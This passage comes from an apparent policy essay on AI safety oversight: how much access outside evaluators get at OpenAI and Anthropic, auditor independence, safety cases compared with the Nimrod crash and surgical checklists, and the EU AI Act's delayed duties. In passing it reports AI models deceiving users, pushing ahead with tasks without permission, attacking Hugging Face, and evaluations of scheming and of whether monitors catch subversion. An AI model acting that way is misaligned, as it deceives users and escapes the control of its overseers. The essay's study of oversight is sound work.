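| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about whether models secretly work against their developers |
| Access to material | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, code, training data and test results |
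| Access to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can propose others |
| Can the company block a report? | No, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | No, but it can ask for the redaction of confidential material, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Can the evaluator object in public? | Yes, it can say whether a redaction was justified | Yes, it can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions |

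Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, according to terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only particular models and periods, and that OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

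ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes narrower assignments for the other three. METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, helps OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish them. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps fix a training run has a stake in the result, so its report is weaker evidence for outsiders than one from a group that only inspects.

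Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several safety researchers think the company has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

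Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom than METR. It sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest need its approval before they publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, and METR is the only one in the top tier.

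### Payment and dependence

Neither company appears to have published what it pays its evaluators, if anything. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says its evaluators should own no part of it and not depend on it financially. METR is well placed to meet that condition because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. However, an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, acknowledged that some AI companies had given METR non-public access to their models and free computing credits.

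An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access to a company's unreleased models if it upsets the company. Evaluators need this access to do their work, attract donors and recruit staff, and no federal law requires developers to grant it. In the formula, V would then be the value of being invited back. This dependence is weaker than Andersen's on Enron, because an evaluator cut off after a damning report would probably gain in reputation and might attract more donations. But the risk of losing access could still tempt a small group to soften its wording.

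The companies' first negotiating positions suggest this worry is reasonable. As recently as October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted by Reuters in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should publish "without editorial control". Anthropic said the account did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports. Anthropic's final terms for METR were much more generous than the position Reuters described.

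The companies feared, with some reason, that trade secrets would leak, because evaluators may work with several competitors. One proposal in the talks would have barred evaluators placed at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also make an evaluator depend on a single client. Anthropic's arrangement with METR handles the same problem by keeping the six researchers' work separate from METR colleagues on other projects.

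Outsiders struggle to judge redactions, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which cites Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information before publication. The researchers said their main conclusions had survived. More than 200 scientists and researchers have since signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies.

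### The case for auditors the company chooses

A company that picks its own auditor can start an audit quickly. OpenAI signed its four agreements about two months after Altman's promise, while a law would need votes, rules, a budget and staff before anyone tested a model. Developers release new models every few weeks, so even a good audit is of limited use if it comes two years from now.

Few people know how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities, and many of them work for the companies or for groups such as METR and Apollo. A company knows which of these groups understand its systems, which helps it choose a suitable auditor. Voluntary access can also be deeper than compulsory access, because a company that expects a fine is likely to bring lawyers to meetings. Anthropic, which gives METR access voluntarily, tells its staff to treat METR's team much like colleagues.

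Invited reviewers have also produced detailed public criticism. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, and METR (2026) reviewed that argument. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, explaining how they differed. Readers of financial audits can rarely see such changes.

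These benefits depend on the company choosing a demanding reviewer and keeping it after unfavorable findings. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far picked respected groups. The Accord would let a less careful company hire a lenient reviewer and still report that it had an independent auditor.

### Evaluators the company cannot dismiss

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and their agency can order it to change its conduct. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can publish but not order changes. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company that would benefit from more demand for testing, says banks also get whole teams with decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent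 researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

Some members of Congress want evaluators closer to the banking model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is one of three major proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

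Government evaluators would not fear losing a client, but they could fail in other ways. An agency may struggle to match the industry's salaries, and an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to be lenient with it. An administration that prefers to let the industry police itself could also leave evaluator posts unfilled. Gujarat's court brought in private auditors because it thought government inspectors were failing.

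The Gujarat experiment points to a compromise. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could use the money to assign private evaluators and have a second group repeat some of their tests. This would still draw on the outside groups' skills, but companies could no longer choose who evaluates them. Another proposal for AI, in which private regulators compete for clients, would bring back the problem of regulators fearing the loss of a client.

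Having a second team repeat an auditor's tests should work better for AI than it did for pollution in Gujarat, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model that was tested, whereas a factory's emissions may change within ten days. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because only a handful of groups can evaluate the most advanced models, and one of them, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gujarat had 34 audit firms available in the second year. An evaluator also needs months to learn how a company works, so assignments would have to be long, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial audits.

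Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder still. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the soot again to see who was right. But if two evaluators disagree about whether a company's monitoring would catch a deceptive model, there may be no measurement that shows which of them is right.

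## When safety paperwork replaces safety work, and when it improves it

Even an independent evaluator usually starts from documents that the company wrote, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Writing such a document can make a company safer, because someone who has to explain why a system is safe may notice that it isn't. But people inside and outside the company can also start to treat the document as proof that the system is safe. Symbolic compliance usually develops this way, and it seldom requires anyone to lie.

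### How documents come to stand for safety

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, examined the spread of auditing in Britain. Auditors can't watch everything a large organisation does, so they mostly check its internal controls, such as whether it has a policy, whether someone signed the form and whether the log has entries. The organisation learns to produce the records that auditors look for. Power called auditing a ritual because it reassures people whether or not the work has improved. Staff in some organisations keep the audit separate from their real work, so the audit changes little, while staff in others reshape their work around what they can document. Power's argument is general, and he did not measure how often either happens.

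Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, studied how companies' own procedures influence the courts. American law forbids discrimination at work but specifies little about what an employer must do to prevent it. Employers responded with grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as the way to comply. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that these procedures became symbols of compliance inside firms and later influenced how judges understood compliance. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the law takes part of its content from the organisations it is supposed to control.

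In a sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers were much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on such procedures. The procedures may not have caused those wins, since a fair employer is probably more likely to have a good grievance procedure, and a judge who has already decided for the employer may cite the procedure as a reason. But relying on a procedure is a mistake when nobody in court asks whether the employer ever investigated a complaint. A judge deciding whether a developer had complied with SB 53 could make the same mistake.

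Ari Waldman found a similar process in technology firms. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products, and watched product demonstrations. He concluded that trainings, audits and paper trails were standing in for adherence to privacy law. One common document, the privacy impact assessment, covers how a product will use personal data and what could go wrong. If an employee completes it after the engineers have finished the product, it will probably change nothing. In a later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman argued that people who repeatedly complete these forms come to think that privacy law consists of filling out documents.

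Some specialists disagree. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) quotes one who called it a "false conclusion" that assessments don't work. A privacy scholar on the blog TeachPrivacy accepts many of Waldman's criticisms but thinks privacy programmes are generally good. Earlier research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that chief privacy officers with real power got their companies to build privacy into products. Both accounts may be accurate, because Bamberger and Mulligan concentrated on those officers while Waldman also talked to engineers. A company's leaders can sincerely support a policy that hardly reaches the people who write the code. Neither kind of interview can establish whether customers' data became safer.

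Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish "safety work", which is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as meetings and risk assessments, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, though it may also prevent injuries. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a hostile commentary on their paper, lists their four kinds of safety work. The table adds examples from AI.

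| Kind of safety work | Purpose | What it might be at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirm that people value safety and are achieving it | The chief executive opens a staff meeting with a talk on safety |
| Demonstrated | Prove safety to outsiders | Staff publish a safety report with a new model |
| Administrative | Set and follow clear rules | A researcher completes a form before a training run |
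| Physical | Change the working environment | Engineers cut the training computers off from the internet |

Only the physical work reduces danger directly. The other kinds can help if they lead to physical work, for example when a question on the researcher's form prompts the engineers to cut the connection. But according to the commentary, all four miss the point, which is to help people deal with risk as they work.

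In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed safety staff at work and found that they did mostly social, demonstrated and administrative work. The staff struggled to bring about physical changes because line managers' goals took priority over their advice. Many could not say what a given task was for. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020), Provan describes how such tasks pile up and warns that they can increase risk by making workers cynical about safety. An inspector who asks only for documents will encourage more such paperwork.

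### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the aircrew are competent to fly a certain mission. The argument is that they have trained for it, stayed in practice and passed regular assessments, and the evidence includes course reports and flying logbooks. The argument needs this evidence to support it, but it also explains why the evidence matters, which readers would otherwise have to guess.

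On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and touched a duct that carried very hot air. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, through design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

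BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team drew up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. His summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

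BAE Systems had listed the danger that destroyed the aircraft as hazard H73 but never assessed it properly. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the work and did not disclose how much was missing. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later marked H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. Also in 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a wake-up call.

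He traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Once people believe that, a safety case looks like a form to complete. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he added that none of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, had helped to write the case, and very few knew it existed. He had found similar faults in military safety cases generally, with consultants writing long ones partly to justify their invoices and giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

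Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash, although the paperwork did not cause the fire and he also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation. His conclusion is plausible, since the safety case already named the hazard and its writers needed only to take it seriously. It is harder to say how typical the Nimrod was, because inquiries examine the safety cases of aircraft that crash, while a safety case that leads engineers to move a pipe rarely attracts attention.

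Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 still called them "invaluable". But he wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and he wanted the military to write its own, with major input from the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would aim to manage risks rather than prove safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the military aviation regulator that the government created in response. Renaming safety cases was among the four it rejected.

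### Safety cases for AI training

OpenAI took up the idea after its models attacked Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines it published on September 28, 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines did not cover the use of finished models. By November 18, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before public release.

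Several of the proposals would address faults like those in the Nimrod case. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the vetoes, performance reviews and automatic pauses in the table below. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, summarises the provisions on dissent and remaining risk.

| Fault in the Nimrod case | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|
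| The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully | Several senior managers review the case, and any one of them can veto the run |
| People assumed the aircraft was safe anyway | Staff record dissents and write "pre-mortems", which imagine that the run has gone wrong |
| BAE Systems did not disclose how many hazards it had left open | The case gives a complete account of the remaining risks |
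| The ministry left the thinking to contractors | Managers in charge of the run answer for the case in their performance reviews |
| Few people at the aircraft's base knew the case existed | A run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a serious alert in time |

Because the performance reviews tie a manager's career to a safety case, they could encourage the manager to find its flaws before anyone else does, or to make it look flawless. The managers with vetoes all work for a company that wants the run to go ahead. Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He would count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He thinks OpenAI's list is good but would not amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

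One of his worries is that the guidelines rely on listing risks. The Nimrod's engineers knew that fuel burns when it touches a hot enough pipe, but they ignored this hazard after writing it down. People writing an AI safety case may not even know which risks to list. It is also unclear how low a risk must be for the case to succeed, since most developers define acceptable risk only vaguely.

Proponents of safety cases want people to look for reasons the argument might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a checklist of defeaters for the claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Safety case authors must say whether they have looked for evidence against that claim. In one example, they become less confident in a method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities after reading a well-argued but little-cited paper.

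Outsiders can look for defeaters too. Google DeepMind let outside reviewers examine its argument that a model was unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims against its developer). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings" when they judged the case by the rigour such a decision demands. They attributed these to the state of the field rather than to the company, and worried that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases.

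A post by thezvi lists four claims that evaluators from Apollo Research are testing at OpenAI: training did not reward models for subverting their developers, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Writing the claims out separately shows how they are connected. A clean record from internal use is reassuring only if monitors would have caught an attempt, so if the detection claim failed, the claim about internal use would be weaker too. A reader could miss that connection in a report that only listed test results.

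Early signs suggest that internal evidence can stop a product. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and pushed ahead with tasks without permission. The safety-case guidelines came out at almost the same time, so they probably had little influence on the decision. The decision was also fairly easy, because customers would not have liked the model. Companies will find it harder to act on a safety case against a model that customers would love.

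David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned in October 2026 and said that the company's culture was "broken". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'* reports that he wants AI companies to hire safety experts from industries like nuclear power and to work more like nuclear plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He did not think that today's tests could guarantee a model's behaviour after release.

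### The surgical checklist

The best evidence that a simple document can save lives comes from surgery. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published a test of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. The surgical team goes through the checklist's 19 items aloud in three stages, before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, check whether the patient needs antibiotics, and count the instruments and sponges.

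In an earlier study, deaths fell by almost half and major complications by more than a third after hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist. Governments and hospitals quickly adopted it, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared surgical outcomes at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each introduced a checklist. The hospitals reported using it in more than 90% of operations, yet neither deaths nor complications fell significantly.

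| | Eight hospitals (Haynes) | Ontario (Urbach) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | About 109,000 and 106,000 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Major complications (Haynes) or any complication (Urbach) | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Source of the data | Collectors who followed the patients | Administrative records |

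Chance can't account for the difference between the two studies, because Ontario's figures are compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with a fall of nearly half.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, thought it likely that many Ontario teams had not really used the checklist. A nurse can tick 19 boxes alone while the surgeon gets on with the operation, and the hospital can still report full compliance. Suppose the checklist prevents 36% of complications when a team uses it properly, as in Haynes's study. If teams did so in 90% of Ontario's operations, the complication rate should have fallen from 3.86% to

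3.86 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.36) = 2.6%

If they did so in only 10%, it should have fallen to

3.86 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.36) = 3.7%

Ontario's result is compatible with the lower rate of use but not the higher one. That fits Leape's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a checklist with almost no effect would produce the same result. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* reports that observers often saw surgical teams fall short of full compliance during operations, and that some specialties did better than others.

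Haynes's study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no control group and compared each hospital with its own past, so other improvements made at the same time would count in the checklist's favour. The hospitals had agreed to take part, and staff may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. The size of the effect is also a little surprising, because the share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%.

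The quality of a hospital's care before the checklist may also matter. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact* reports that patients at a 500-bed hospital in Chile had almost 30% lower odds of dying after the checklist was introduced, and suggests that there is less to gain where care is already very good. This could explain part of Ontario's result, but complications also fell at the richer hospitals in Haynes's study.

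*Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* found limited evidence that checklists work, and *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, which covers 25 studies of the surgical checklist, found mixed results. In one of those studies, from the United States, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall deaths and the other types of infection did not change significantly. When a study checks that many outcomes, one will sometimes improve by chance. None of the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* was a randomised trial.

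Arvid Haugen and colleagues ran a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, published in 2015. Surgical departments started using the checklist in a random order, so the researchers could compare those that had started with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. At 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, deaths after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% over three years, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably keener than most, so this is weaker evidence than the Norwegian trial. Together, the two studies make it likely that the checklist makes surgery safer when teams take it seriously, though perhaps by less than Haynes's study found.

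### Plans that reduced pollution

Required planning has a better record in pollution control than the Nimrod case might suggest. During the 1990s, more than a dozen American states required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing it. Many, like Massachusetts, did not require factories to carry out the plan. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used federally required yearly reports on toxic releases to compare factories under these laws with factories elsewhere. Releases fell further at the factories that had to plan, by roughly 30%. Those factories were also more likely to make changes at the source, such as replacing a toxic ingredient.

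The effect seems to have faded after about six years. One likely reason is that planning reveals savings nobody had looked for. A factory that loses less solvent has to buy less, so its managers may follow the plan even if nobody orders them to. Once they have made the cheap changes, they have less to gain from the plan.

Factories report their own releases, so actual releases could have fallen less than the reports show. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. The study still found strong evidence that state and federal pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases. Bennear's results are a fair reason to be less pessimistic than Coglianese and Nash about plans that firms write themselves, including frontier safety frameworks.

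### When the paperwork helps

Comparing a military aircraft, an operating theatre and a chemical plant can't isolate a cause, and nobody has assigned companies at random to write safety cases. Still, the three examples differ in ways that bear on how AI developers should write their safety cases.

One difference is who takes part. The surgical team goes through the checklist together, but the crews at RAF Kinloss took no part in the Nimrod's safety case. The British military now requires safety case authors to show that the people who operate and maintain an aircraft have taken an effective part. *MASSC Issue 3* offers no template, so that people will think the argument through. At an AI company, the equivalent people are the engineers who run the training and the on-call staff who answer alerts. A policy team working without them could write a more polished document, but might not know which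 alarms staff ignore.

Safety paperwork also works better when someone has to act on it. Surgical teams use the checklist while the surgeon can still stop, and if an antibiotic is missing, the next step is obvious. Research on workplace diversity supports the same point. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces for *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006) and found the broadest gains in diversity where employers had made particular people responsible for results. Diversity training and evaluations of managers achieved the least. By that standard, the managers' veto is the most important part of OpenAI's guidelines, provided they sometimes use it.

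Somebody also has to check the safety work itself. After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, a former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors had followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate, as Haddon-Cave recounted in 2017. Records can improve with little change in practice. A study covered by the review of medical checklists tested one for urinary catheters, which hospitals often leave in patients who don't need them. The share of catheters with a doctor's order rose from 43% to 63%, but appropriate use did not rise significantly. An AI evaluator can check more than paperwork by trying to get a model past the company's monitors, as well as reading the company's account of how the monitors work.

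The hardest condition to meet is that the people writing the document must be able to report bad news without hurting their company. A factory that finds a leaking solvent tank saves money by fixing it, but a developer that finds an unresolved hazard in its safety case may lose weeks to its rivals, and its managers know that before they start writing.

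## Compliance burdens, delays and exemptions for existing products

A required test or safety case takes up the time of people who might otherwise look for dangers nobody has listed. It also costs money, so a legislature may postpone a demanding rule or exempt products already on sale.

### Safety staff tied to an outdated test

The 2023 forum essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates the first problem with an invented conversation. Alice works on safety at an AI company and is worried about some of a new model's abilities, which she has not fully explored. The company needs a federal agency's approval to release it, and the agency objects that the model recognises some faces less well than the previous version, particularly faces with tattoos or heavy piercings. Congress passed the agency's rules before anyone had invented the technique that worries Alice.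 Her manager agrees that the rules are out of date, but tells her to work only on the face recognition problem or lose her job.

Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort. A legal duty makes the shift more abrupt, because the company can't release its AI model until someone has done the required task.

The story depends on some assumptions that may not hold. The company apparently can't hire anyone else to fix the face recognition. That is realistic for a few months, since few people have the skills, but over several years a legal duty should lead companies to hire more safety staff. The story also assumes that Alice would have continued her own investigation without the law. She had already spent two months on it, a colleague had spent another, and neither had found anything dangerous. Her manager's boss had been impatient for weeks, so the company might well have stopped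 her anyway and released the model.

It is also unclear how much work like Alice's there is to displace. Most of the companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored had not committed to looking for unknown risks. Some may do so anyway, but at a company that doesn't, even an outdated test displaces none of this work.

The essay argues that lawmakers will almost certainly choose the wrong requirements, because AI safety researchers disagree so much about which ones are right. But a requirement can be useful without being the best one, and a law could require the open-ended search that Alice wants to do. The argument is strongest against detailed tests that only a legislature can change.

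In another of the essay's stories, researchers outside the big companies request computing power for a harmless study of how models work inside. The agency keeps refusing, although it approves far larger requests from AI companies and defence contractors, which know the officials and make the kind of request the form was designed for. All the stories are invented and are meant to illustrate patterns rather than predict events.

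### The Michigan infection project

The essay cites institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people in the United States, as a real case of misdirected effort. Their best-known clash with safety work involved a hospital checklist that came before the surgical checklist Haynes tested.

Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, led a project in 103 intensive care units in Michigan. According to Foubister, the project used a five-step checklist to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. The steps included washing hands and wearing a sterile gown and gloves. In 2006, Pronovost and his colleagues reported that the average rate had fallen within 18 months from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use.

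Pronovost had submitted the project to the Johns Hopkins review board beforehand, and the board had judged it exempt from full review. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) disagreed. It addressed allegations against the project in a letter to the university (OHRP, 2007), and in November 2007 it ruled that the project had broken the rules on research. The main reason, according to The Hospitalist's *SHM to Challenge OHRP's Checklist Ruling* (2008), was that the researchers had not submitted their plans to the participating hospitals' review boards.

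The surgeon and writer Gawande (2007) attacked the ruling in the New York Times in *A Lifesaving Checklist*. Hospitals could go on using the checklist, as ECRI's *Michigan’s Focus on ICU Patient Safety Achieves Success* (2008) explained at the time, though people often retell the case as one in which officials banned a life-saving checklist. *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse* quotes a hospital's account that it stopped collecting infection data and reporting it to the project until its own board had reviewed the work.

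The office reasoned in a January 2008 statement, quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*, that the project was research because its purpose was to find out whether the checklist reduced infections. The rules on research exist because doctors had experimented on patients without their consent. Oddly, under these rules a hospital could adopt the checklist without asking anyone but needed approval to study whether it worked.

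The dispute ended quickly. On February 14, 2008, OHRP (2008) accepted the Michigan hospital association's corrective actions and acknowledged that federal funding for the project had ended in 2005. It then announced that the hospitals could continue using the checklist because they now used it only to treat patients. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for a quick review and a waiver of patient consent.

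The direct harm was therefore probably small, a gap of some weeks in the data. The larger fear was that other hospitals would avoid similar projects, and it led the Society of Hospital Medicine to organise a coalition against the ruling. Whether they did is hard to check, because projects that never start leave no record. An AI law could discourage measurement in the same way if it placed heavy duties on developers that test for a hazard and find one, but none on developers that don't test.

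### When a strict rule leads to no rule

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990) that overregulation produces underregulation. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency to limit hazardous air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety", and seemed to leave no room for considering cost. Many of these pollutants cause cancer and have no known safe dose, so a literal reading could have closed whole industries. The agency avoided that by regulating only seven pollutants in 20 years.

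Europe has had similar difficulty with the AI Act, although the main obstacle has been a lack of preparation rather than an impossible goal. The Act's longest set of duties applies to high-risk systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, policing and migration. Others are safety components built into products such as medical devices and lifts.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) summarises the duties of a provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must control the quality of its data, keep documents and records, inform users, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets these requirements.

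The Act does not define how accurate a hiring tool must be or how anyone should test it. Technical standards are meant to supply these details. Following them is voluntary, but a company that does is legally presumed to comply, and in some cases can assess itself instead of paying an outside body. The Commission asked Europe's two main standards organisations to write the standards, but the organisations missed both deadlines, according to a timeline updated in October 2026 in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Many national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

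| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems |
| April 2025 | The standards organisations miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the second deadline, and many governments miss theirs for naming authorities |
| July 27, 2026 | An amendment postponing the duties takes effect, six days before most of them were due to start |
| October 2026 | The first standard appears, on quality management |
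| December 2, 2027 | Duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months late |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties start for systems built into regulated products, 12 months late |

The amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus. Its preamble attributes higher-than-expected compliance costs to the missing standards and authorities. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said when she proposed the delay that it was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

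The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards or other guidance were available, and by a final date at the latest. The adopted law sets fixed dates instead. This gives companies more certainty and removes an incentive for them to delay the standards, which they help to write. But the duties could again fall due before the standards are ready, and all but one were still in development in October 2026.

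### How much the delay saves

The Commission's staff admitted that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the Act costs businesses, because most of it had not yet applied. They relied mainly on a 2021 impact assessment and a small survey from September 2025.

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with the high-risk duties | About €10,000 a company, as a theoretical maximum | 2021 assessment, for companies that follow standard business procedures |
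| Verification | €3,000 to €7,500 | 2021 assessment, for some high-risk systems |
| All providers together | €100 million to €500 million a year, plus €100 million for verification | 2021 assessment, if standards exist |
| Extra cost without standards | €68 million to €204 million a year | A 34% increase, from the 2025 survey |

The last row is the saving that the staff attributed to waiting for standards. They calculated it as

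0.34 × (€100m + €100m) = €68m

0.34 × (€500m + €100m) = €204m

The 34% rests on very little. The survey had 44 responses, all from companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early, and each could choose which questions to answer. On this question, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13.33% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 26.67% expected 20% to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. These percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so the number of companies that answered was probably 15 or 30. The staff do not explain how they got their average, but taking 80% for the first group and the midpoint for each of the others gives

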